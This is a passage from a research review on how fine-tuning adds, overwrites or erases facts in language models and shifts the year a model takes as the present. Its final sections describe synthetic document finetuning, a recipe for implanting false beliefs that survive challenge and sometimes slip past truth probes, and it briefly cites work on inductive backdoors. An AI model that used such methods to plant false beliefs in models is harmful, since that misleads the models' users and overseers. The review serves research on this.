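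The model may also pay less attention to the subject of the question. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B invented biographies with four attributes, such as university and birth year. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four, but the questions about one attribute covered only people unfamiliar to the model. On that attribute, its accuracy for people it already knew was less than half that of a model trained only on known facts.

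Training on even a few unfamiliar people severely reduced accuracy on facts the model already knew if the training data contained no known examples of the same attribute. The damage was much smaller when known examples remained. Where accuracy fell, the model's attention to the person's name also fell, which suggests that it was relying more on the wording of the question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. Pletenev and colleagues did not match their known facts to the new ones by relation, which may be one reason the known facts helped so little.

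### Erased facts and hidden ones

A fact may still be stored in a model's weights even when the model answers wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues counted erased facts together with facts the model could no longer retrieve, and left separating the two to later work. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated them in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They trained the model on documents about invented people and, in separate runs, on documents about real products whose manufacturers it did not know. The training data did not repeat any old facts.

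Recall of old facts fell sharply in both runs, and with real products it never recovered. With invented people, it fell while the model could still recall almost none of the new facts, recovered as the model learned them, and later declined slowly.

Palit and colleagues then removed the largest component of the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This brought back most of the lost facts in both runs, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Most of the lost facts must therefore still have been in the weights.

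The proposed explanation for the early fall is that, at the start of training, every new example pushes the model towards the kind of answer found in the new data. This shared push hides the old answers but leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact. It fades once it no longer helps the model predict the new answers. In the product run it kept helping, because the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer. The slow, lasting decline comes from changes to individual facts.

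This timing complicates early stopping. In PaLM, most of the harm appeared late in training, but a developer who stopped OLMo early could stop when the harm was greatest, with the old facts hidden and the new ones not yet learned. None of the new answers in Palit and colleagues' experiment began with the same token as any of the old answers they tracked, which may have made the early fall unusually steep.

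Some apparent losses come only from the way a model words its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on TriviaQA, which requires exact answers, fell from 65% to 44%, but its accuracy barely changed on a sample of the same questions rewritten as multiple choice. Of 300 lost answers they examined, 77% were too wordy or in the wrong format. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the 300.

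Wording probably explains less of the damage in the two main experiments. Gekhman and colleagues used the same question format for training and testing. Pletenev and colleagues put four solved examples in every test prompt and accepted any response that contained the right answer.

### Keeping old facts while adding new ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether updating only part of the network would protect old facts. They trained Qwen on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

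| What training changed | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| MLP layers only | 94% | 78% |
| All layers | 95% | 78% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Training only the MLP layers, as Pletenev and colleagues did with LoRA, did not protect the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tried LoRA at several ranks and other ways of limiting the weight changes, and accuracy on old facts still ended between 78% and 84%.

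Self-distillation did much better. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then trained on both known and Unknown facts with an added penalty:

`L = L_task + λ KL(p_teacher || p_model)`

L_task is the ordinary training loss. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets its weight. The model's weights can change as long as its predictions stay close to the teacher's. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary training, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

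A similar penalty can also protect a model's general behaviour, depending on the choice of text. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three small models on 9,600 question-answer pairs about new facts. Scores on tests that require written responses, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems, fell by an average of 35 points, while scores on MMLU, which requires no written response, fell by only 0.4. The median response to the instruction-following prompts shrank from 190 words to 20, closer to the length of the short answers in the training data.

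Shi and colleagues' remedy has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions, then penalizes the fine-tuned model for diverging from the original on those responses. This reduced the average loss across five tests, including MMLU, from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned about as many new facts as before. Applying the penalty to the new answers instead left a loss of 20.6 points. Shi and colleagues did not test open questions about old facts, so their results don't show whether replaying general instructions would protect those facts as well as self-distillation did.

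## Replacing outdated facts and changing the year a model takes as the present

In the forgetting experiments, every lost fact counts as damage. But a developer wants the model to forget an outdated fact and to give the new answer wherever it used to give the old one.

### Updates through the commercial services of 2024

In FineTuneBench (November 2024), Wu and colleagues compared adding new facts with replacing existing ones, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores apply only to those services.

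The questions about news and invented people tested new knowledge. The updates to existing knowledge were the renamed functions, from 200 scikit-learn files, and 125 real changes to medical guidelines, which the team took from reference services for doctors. Training on updates lasted up to 20 epochs instead of 30 because the scores levelled off sooner.

Wu and colleagues tested the new facts by rewording the training questions. They tested the guidelines by describing a patient and asking what to do, and the renamed functions by asking for a line of code that used one.

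| Facts | Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (new) | Trained wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News (new) | Reworded question | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| People (new) | Trained wording | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| People (new) | Reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Code (updated) | Trained wording | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
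| Code (updated) | Line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Guidelines (updated) | Trained wording | 96% | 60% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
| Guidelines (updated) | Patient case | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |

When the wording differed from the training data, the five models averaged 37% on new facts and 19% on updated ones. Without the two Gemini models, the averages were about 60% and 25%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that overwriting is harder because the new fact has to replace the old one everywhere the model uses it. For example, after training, GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the new age threshold for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus. But when the question described a healthy 72-year-old, it recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60.

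However, the two averages come from different kinds of test, so they don't isolate this difficulty. A model can answer a reworded question by repeating the trained answer, but it has to apply that answer to a patient case or a line of code. The models also failed to apply new facts when answering yes-or-no questions about the invented people. Much of the gap between 37% and 19% could therefore come from the difference between the tests.

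Scores on the trained wording are easier to compare. The OpenAI models learned the new function names about as well as the new facts, so they could replace an old answer when tested on the exact wording they were trained on. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o learned the guidelines less well, but both did at least as well on the patient cases as on reworded questions about invented people. Some of the patient cases may have been answerable without the update, since even the Gemini models got 16% and 22% of them right.

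Wu and colleagues point out that the code test requires the model to learn a made-up function name as well as overwrite the old one, whereas a guideline update may only have to shift the model's choice among answers it could already have given. GPT-4o learned in training that the function "chi2" was now called "chi_squared", but when asked to write code with it, the model used "chi2_stat", which is neither the old name nor the new one.

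### When updated facts were easier to learn

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in models that accept images as well as text. The updates used questions about pictures that two models had answered correctly, many of them about plants and birds, and GPT-4o made up a different answer to each. The new facts concerned people, films and other subjects that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025, after the release of both models. The test questions used new wording and new pictures.

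| Model and method | Updated facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, full fine-tuning | 35.2% | 17.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, LoRA | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, correct fact in the prompt | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full fine-tuning | 38.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LoRA | 31.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct fact in the prompt | 69.4% | 79.4% |

Fu and colleagues think the models learned updates more easily because they could build on what they already knew about the subject. A model that could answer a question about a bird before training can presumably recognise the bird, so it only has to learn the new answer, whereas for a person who has just become well known it has to learn the face too. The two sets also cover different subjects, so this benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of already having an answer any better than FineTuneBench does.

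Removing the old answers was easier than teaching the new ones. After full fine-tuning, InternVL gave its old answer to only 6% of the updated questions, but it gave neither the old nor the new answer to at least 59%.

The old knowledge did more harm when the models had to choose between competing answers. The original models did worse on updated facts than on new ones when the prompt included the correct fact. The fine-tuned models also did worse on updated facts in multiple-choice tests. Fu and colleagues think the old knowledge acted as a distraction in these tests.

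Overwriting old facts also damaged other abilities more than adding new ones did, although the two training sets were similar in size. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, full fine-tuning lowered InternVL's score from 1,688 to 1,091 with new facts and to 499 with updates. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, the score fell from 89.6 to 82.9 with new facts and to 49.9 with updates. LoRA reduced the losses, but updates still did more harm than new facts.

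This agrees with the earlier text-only results in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, where GPT-2 small lost more of its old knowledge as the number of contradictory facts rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A developer with many outdated facts to replace therefore has reason to look for a more efficient method than overwriting them one by one, whether with short questions or with large sets of documents.

### The stated year and the implied year

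Many answers become outdated simply because time has passed. If a model stored the current year in one place, a developer could change it there, and every answer that depended on the date might change too. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) tested this idea with two measures.

The stated year is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers averaged the answers to ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

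The implied year is the year a model takes as the present, judged by the verb it chooses after "In [year] there". If it continues "In 1960 there" with "was", it treats 1960 as past. The researchers tried one year after another and compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future verbs are more probable.

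For 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Cheng and colleagues' method, which finds the Wikipedia versions a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

A model acquires its implied year and its stated year at different times. The implied year of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second, which used a different mix of text. Simple counts of years and verbs in the training text moved in the same direction. The stated year was still erratic at that point, averaging 2011 over the ten requests with a standard deviation of 15 years.

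After SFT, the model answered 2023 to all ten requests. When Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the training without examples containing numbers of 1,000 or more, every answer was 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the model settle on one year, but the dates in the examples helped determine which one.

### Prompts, shifted dates and weight edits

The simplest way to change the year is to state a new one in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 with a system prompt stating that the current year was 2023. They then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year it implied matched in 1.7%.

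Without the special training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The implied year stayed within 2019–2030 in both models. The few matches therefore came from prompts that named a year close to the one the model already implied.

Larger models gave more mixed results. With only a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and implied it in 53% of cases. Qwen3.5-4B also stated it every time, but implied it in fewer than 1%. Gemma 3 4B did better on the implied year (40%) than on the stated one (23%). These figures count only exact matches, so a model that is always one year off scores zero. Even so, no model changed its implied year as reliably as the best ones changed their stated year.

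Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the weights. One was year-shifted training, in which they moved all the years in the SFT data forward or backward by the same number. With a shift of 18, for example, 2023 became 2041 and 2000 became 2018. They trained eight models, each with a different shift.

Weight editing calculates a small change to selected layers that should make the model give a chosen answer, without training on a large set of examples. To change the stated year, the researchers used ROME, which edits a single fact, with prompts that ended in "The current year is". To change the implied year, they used MEMIT, which edits many associations at once, to link individual years to new verb tenses, using sentences that differed from the test sentence.

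| Target year | Shifted training: stated | Shifted training: implied | Edit of stated year: stated | Edit of stated year: implied | Edit of implied year: stated | Edit of implied year: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
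| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

Year-shifted training moved the stated year to within a year of the target in all eight models, but the implied year matched the target in only one, the model trained toward 2029. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the models with targets of 2017 and 2041 as near misses. The 2017 result is weak evidence that training moved the implied year, because the implied year was 2020 for all four past targets.

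Shifts into the near future appear to have worked better, with implied years of 2040 and 2050 for targets of 2041 and 2058. But the implied year only marks where the present and future verbs first become more probable, and a model can cross that point while choosing poor verbs for many other years. The researchers therefore also measured how far the verb probabilities were from ideal across the whole range from 1900 to 2250:

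`ACE = −(1/n) Σ_y log p_y(correct tense)`

Here n is the number of years, and p_y is the probability the model gives to the tense that would be correct for year y if the target year were the present. A perfect model scores 0. With natural logarithms, a model that gave past and non-past verbs equal probability in every year would score 0.69. The models shifted to 2029, 2041 and 2058 all did worse, scoring 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52. The one exact match is therefore much less successful than it looks.

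The edits of the implied year scored between 0.00 and 0.10, so they changed the verbs across the whole range. They left the stated year at 2022 or 2023, and the edits of the stated year left the implied year almost unchanged. The researchers tested each edit separately, and applying both to the same model might change both years.

### Why the two years can separate

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose that a model finds the right tense for a year much as it recalls a fact about a person, with the year as the subject and the tense as one of its attributes. To test this, they gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 a sentence with one year and replaced a single component of its internal activity with the value from a sentence with a different year. In layers 4 to 22, this swap at the last token of the year reliably changed the tense of the verb, while swapping a randomly chosen component did not.

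They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. When they asked for the date or year in four ways, switching off a few layers at a time, the layers and words that mattered changed with the wording. They conclude that the implied year is embedded in the language a model learns during pretraining, while the stated year is a shallower product of post-training and therefore easier to change.

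The implied year may not represent a belief about the present. The model's probabilities for "was", "will" and the other verbs were close to how often each verb followed each year in its training text. The test may therefore measure a pattern in English written up to 2023, and there is little reason to expect a prompt about the date to change that pattern. It still matters in practice, because a model that correctly states that it is 2035 could then write about 2030 as if it were in the future.

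### Old bird names and the answers of one year

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that fine-tuning a model to give outdated names for birds appeared to make it behave as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it described the telegraph as a major recent invention.

The bird-name result may not conflict with the finding that year-shifted training could not move the implied year into the past, because the two use different measures. The bird-name result is based on what a model writes in open conversation, while the year-shifting result is based on which verb it chooses after a date. A model could describe the telegraph as new and still continue "In 1900 there" with "was". Giving the bird-name model the verb test would show whether it does.

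Differences in the training data could also matter. Year-shifted examples are modern conversations with altered numbers, so a model can learn them by changing only the numbers it writes. Old bird names appear in real texts from the period, alongside other words and ideas of the time, so training on the names may strengthen all of these together.

An earlier experiment also found that examples from one period can change a model's answers on other subjects. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers matched the facts of 2019 better than those of any other year, even though its training cutoff was 2022.

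They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, choosing questions that it already answered that way at least sometimes. No question mentioned a year. They then tested the model on questions from other Wikipedia pages, scoring each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. The score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. In another run, training on the answers for 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times the original. Training on answers from random years did not move the model towards a recent year.

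This training selected among answers that Llama 2 had already learned and added little new knowledge. When Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues accepted the correct answer for any year from 2000 to 2023, the score was 55.9 before training on the 2022 answers and 55.4 after. The method can therefore help when a model has learned several versions of a fact and gives an old one, but it can't supply the result of an election held after the model's training cutoff.

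It also shows that the facts a model gives can lag behind both its stated and implied years. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same problem with questions about 18 recurring events and positions, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and one that had been correct earlier for 81%.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning on genuine text from a period can change the probabilities a model gives to different answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions built from English texts published between 1831 and 1930. One test checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that required filling a gap in a passage, Qwen2.5-7B did so 8.6% of the time before fine-tuning on period text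 and 36.2% afterwards. Its score on knowledge and inference questions fell slightly, from 37.0% to 34.4%, so the training probably affected the model's style more than its knowledge.

Something similar happened when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and had it write its own answers. A separate model estimated when each answer was written. On average, the answers appeared 27.5 years too modern before fine-tuning and 2.9 years too modern afterwards. GPT-4.1's score for writing passages suited to a given setting rose from 44.0 to 53.8, but its gap-filling score fell from 65.6 to 38.9 and its knowledge score from 68.9 to 62.7.

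These results are compatible with both the bird names and the failed attempts to shift the year. The measures depend on different parts of the training data. Explicit dates mainly change the year a model states, while authentic material from a period can change its style or its choice among old and new answers. No experiment has yet applied all the measures to the same model, so enough period text might also move the implied year.

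### A model trained only on old text

Instead of changing the year a modern model takes as the present, a developer can train a new model without modern text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Keeping later knowledge out was difficult even at this stage. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books may contain introductions or footnotes by later editors. Levine and colleagues filtered the text with a program that searched for anachronistic phrases, but some later text still got through. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The released model can also give some details of the Second World War,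 the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern knowledge could also have entered talkie during post-training, which turned the base model into one that can hold a conversation. Ordinary chat data would have taught it modern facts, style and ideas of how an assistant should behave. Levine and colleagues therefore made their first question-and-response pairs from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and letter-writing guides.

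The later stages of training did use modern models. In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's responses, and training made the preferred kinds more likely. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to its period. After such training, the smaller version answered in the numbered-list style of modern web articles. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Introducing talkie*, also distinguishes the base model from the chat version, which he considers less pure because modern models helped to tune it.

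Post-training seems to have had a small effect on talkie's knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked talkie about 1,744 historical events before and after its post-training. Their lenient standard required correct information about the event but not the right year.

| Version of talkie | Events up to 1930 | Events after 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8% | 0.3% |
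| Chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Correct answers about later events rose from about three to nine out of 1,025. The Claude models may not have taught talkie the six additional events, because post-training made it much better at answering questions about events it had read about, probably including the few later ones that had slipped into its pretraining text. When the correct year was also required, neither version got any later event right. The test would not detect other modern influences, such as social attitudes or the style of an answer.

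Luo and colleagues used a stricter form of post-training for their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Each response had to come from a passage written before the cutoff. It could use only words from that passage and a short list of common function words such as "the". A program rejected any response that used other words. For the larger of two training sets, TypewriterLM learned to write a matching question for each response, producing 287,860 pairs. Claude had written the first 1,000 questions, which people checked.

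Under the lenient standard, the model trained on the larger set correctly answered 20.3% of questions about events before its cutoff, well below the 53.3% for talkie, which is almost twice as large. It also correctly answered 0.6% of questions about later events, compared with 0.4% for its base model, so the strict rule did not eliminate modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the pretraining text. Both came from long-running publications that the library catalogue had dated by the year the series began.

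## Overwriting beliefs with thousands of synthetic documents

In *FineTuneBench*, GPT-4o learned the new age threshold for the RSV vaccine but still used the old one when advising a 72-year-old. Developers use synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to try to replace a fact along with its consequences. They have a language model write thousands of documents that present the new claim as true, then train the target model on them.

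Most SDF experiments use false claims because these make it easy to identify the source of a model's answer. For example, cakes are normally baked at about 350 °F (177 °C). If a model starts to recommend 450 °F (232 °C) after training on documents that give that temperature, it almost certainly learned the figure from those documents.

Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the method in April 2025. In October, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how thoroughly the method changes a model. In the paper, a model "believes" a claim if it answers, reasons and processes text as if the claim were true.

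### From a false world to 40,000 documents

The first step is to write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. One such claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its description includes the discovery of the effect in 2018 research by a Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades and a proposed mechanism in the brain.

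The detail also helps keep the documents consistent. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and the description left out whether this changed the length of a year, one document might contradict another.

A language model then turns the description into training text:

1. It lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
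2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each document in full, at about 500 tokens on average.
4. It criticises and revises each draft.

For most experiments, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens. This cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives a more detailed recipe. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the description, six to ten key facts and a list of 18 document types. Claude Sonnet 5 then combined the document types with six registers (such as journalistic or casual), three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. This allows 1,296 combinations. A final edit removed hedging and any hint of the true fact.

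Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the 40,000 synthetic documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. They used LoRA at rank 64 and computed the loss on every token except a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document.

Without the web pages and the tag, training on so much text about one subject made the model bring up the claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model can learn to expect the subject after the tag instead of everywhere. Together, the web pages and the tag greatly reduced the irrelevant mentions but didn't eliminate them.

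### From plausible to absurd claims

The experiments used 24 false claims in four categories.

| Category | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim directly |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | The real event |
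| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts the claim |

Claims about events after the cutoff add knowledge, while the others overwrite what the model already knows. Most real updates, such as a new age limit for a drug, are probably closest to the plausible end of this range.

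Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer. Because AlphaEdit takes single statements, such as one that changes a cake's baking temperature from 350 °F to 450 °F, the researchers broke each description into separate statements and made an edit for each.

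### Three tests of depth

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a claim in related contexts by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature.

Several tests measured whether the model would stick to the implanted claim when challenged. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Another asked the model to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns.

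For the last kind of test, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. They trained a standard probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to statements for and against the implanted claim.

They also used a stricter "adversarial" probe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and included 20 more subjects that the model was not trained on. They then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether it could tell true from false on the remaining one. If the probe fails on a false claim, the model's representation of that claim resembles its representation of true facts, at least as far as this kind of classifier can detect.

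| Test | Best prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related contexts | Good | Poor | Good, but weaker on egregious claims |
| Resistance to challenge | Falls sharply | Poor | Good, except on some egregious claims |
| Standard probe | Mostly classifies the claims as true | Poor | Mostly classifies the claims as true, except the most egregious |
| Adversarial probe | Detects false claims | Detects false claims | Misses all claims about events after the cutoff and three of five about events before it |

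SDF affected the model's behaviour in settings unlike its training text. The model had trained on English documents, but SDF worked in programming tasks and in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Prompting did about as well as SDF until someone challenged the claim. The challenge test is somewhat unfair to prompting, because when the claim and the challenge both come from instructions, a model can drop the claim just by following the new instruction.

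AlphaEdit often changed one statement or consequence without changing the others to match. The researchers also had trouble writing suitable edits for it. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. If the edit includes that context, AlphaEdit attaches the new answer to the context as well as to the subject, which makes the edit less precise. Writing many versions of each edit didn't consistently help.

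Extra reasoning didn't undo SDF either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to think critically. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the model's agreement with the claims. It switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of cases. In one response, Qwen noted that recipes commonly recommend 350 °F but chose 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so future models could respond differently.

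### How much the tests prove

To score use and resistance, a judge model classified each response as fitting the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses. A high score therefore means that most of the clear responses fitted the false claim, but the model may not have given a clear response every time.

The claims about events after the cutoff are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was often that the event had not happened. The original Llama model already rated many of these versions as likely. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about such events, compared with 20% after training, and the scores exclude these refusals.

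The standard probe is a poor guide to whether a claim will survive a challenge, since it also classified as true claims that were supplied in prompts and that the model soon abandoned. The adversarial probe is a stricter test, but if it detects an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages did, and the probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, so it may have been detecting the writer model's habit of using such words.

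A different method gave results similar to the standard probe's for SDF. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In an SDF model, these words appeared no more strongly for the claim it had learned than for a true fact it recalled, but they still appeared for false claims outside its training. They were also prominent when the original Qwen3-8B read a bare false statement in its prompt, which differs from the standard probe's results for prompted claims. The earlier experiment used persuasive prompts, which may explain the difference.

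### Where SDF fails

Models accepted absurd claims only in some situations. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that described it. Adding a system prompt supporting the claim significantly reduced agreement with egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues tried to use the original model to predict which claims fine-tuning would successfully implant. The model's ratings of the claims' plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success only weakly. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a much better predictor, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation in most of the measures. A developer could therefore run this cheap test before paying to generate thousands of documents.

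Slocum and colleagues could teach a model plausible falsehoods, such as that children dream in black and white, without convincing sources. They put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the model could identify the documents as false when asked. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing them, made no difference.

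One kind of training did prevent the model from adopting the claims. The researchers put the description of the false world in the system prompt of synthetic chats, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer followed the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

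Another possible explanation, which also fits the translation and JSON tasks, is that storing the claim does little to reduce the training loss when the claim is already in the prompt.

Results from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* support this. In training, each document came after a masked statement of its claim. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model learned to follow a claim when the statement was present, but its agreement without the statement stayed at the original level. At both higher rates, agreement also rose without the statement, so stating a claim in the prompt doesn't fully prevent the model from storing it in its weights.

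### Documents, epochs and variety

In tests with 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents, belief usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Ten thousand documents were enough for high scores on direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Scores for egregious claims kept improving with more documents.

A larger set also means more training, so Slocum and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and varied how many different documents the model saw. The news and Wikipedia experiments lacked a comparison like this. For the plausible claims, repeating far fewer documents did not reduce belief. For one egregious claim, agreement on direct questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000, each of which the model would have seen 20 times.

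They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts produced them. At the lowest setting, the documents only paraphrased the original description. More varied documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but made it much better at applying the claim in related contexts. O'Neill and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale, where varied examples reduced the gap between reciting a fact and using it. A developer who tests only with direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that paraphrases are enough.

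The documents had to be clear and consistent. In a set of poor drafts, correcting contradictions and stating the claim more directly brought large improvements, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. The document format still helped somewhat, since plain explanatory text did worse than documents with the same total number of tokens.

The model also needed more repetition when the LoRA addition was smaller. After one epoch, belief was much weaker at rank 1 than at rank 64, but training for ten epochs removed most of the difference. Even a very small change to the weights can therefore hold a detailed false claim, though it takes longer to train.

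These quantities make SDF expensive for a long list of updates. At $80 per guideline, documents for the 125 medical guidelines in *FineTuneBench* would cost $10,000 before training. Plausible updates should need fewer documents, and one model can learn several claims, as the probe experiment with 40 implanted claims shows. That experiment used a smaller model and mainly examined its internal activity, so it doesn't establish how well a model would apply a hundred updates.

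### Chats against documents

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether SDF needs documents. They generated conversations in which a user asked about a subject and an assistant gave an answer based on the false claim. In one, the user wanted reading material for apprentice chefs, and the assistant described 450 °F as the professional standard.

Training on the same kind of chats worked as well as training on documents when both the user's and the assistant's turns counted toward the loss. When only the assistant's turns counted, the model followed the false claims less than it did after training on documents.

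The weaker result therefore came from the mask rather than the conversational form. The mask reduces the amount of text the model learns to predict and excludes any information about the subject in the user's turns. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more. More chats might make up for the fewer tokens, but they wouldn't help if the missing information appeared only in the user's turns.

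For question-answer data, this suggests that developers should consider counting the question toward the loss. In the Zorvathine pair, that would train the model on the melting temperature, which the usual mask leaves out. Adding a second question that asks for the temperature would also train the model on it, while giving the model practice in answering.

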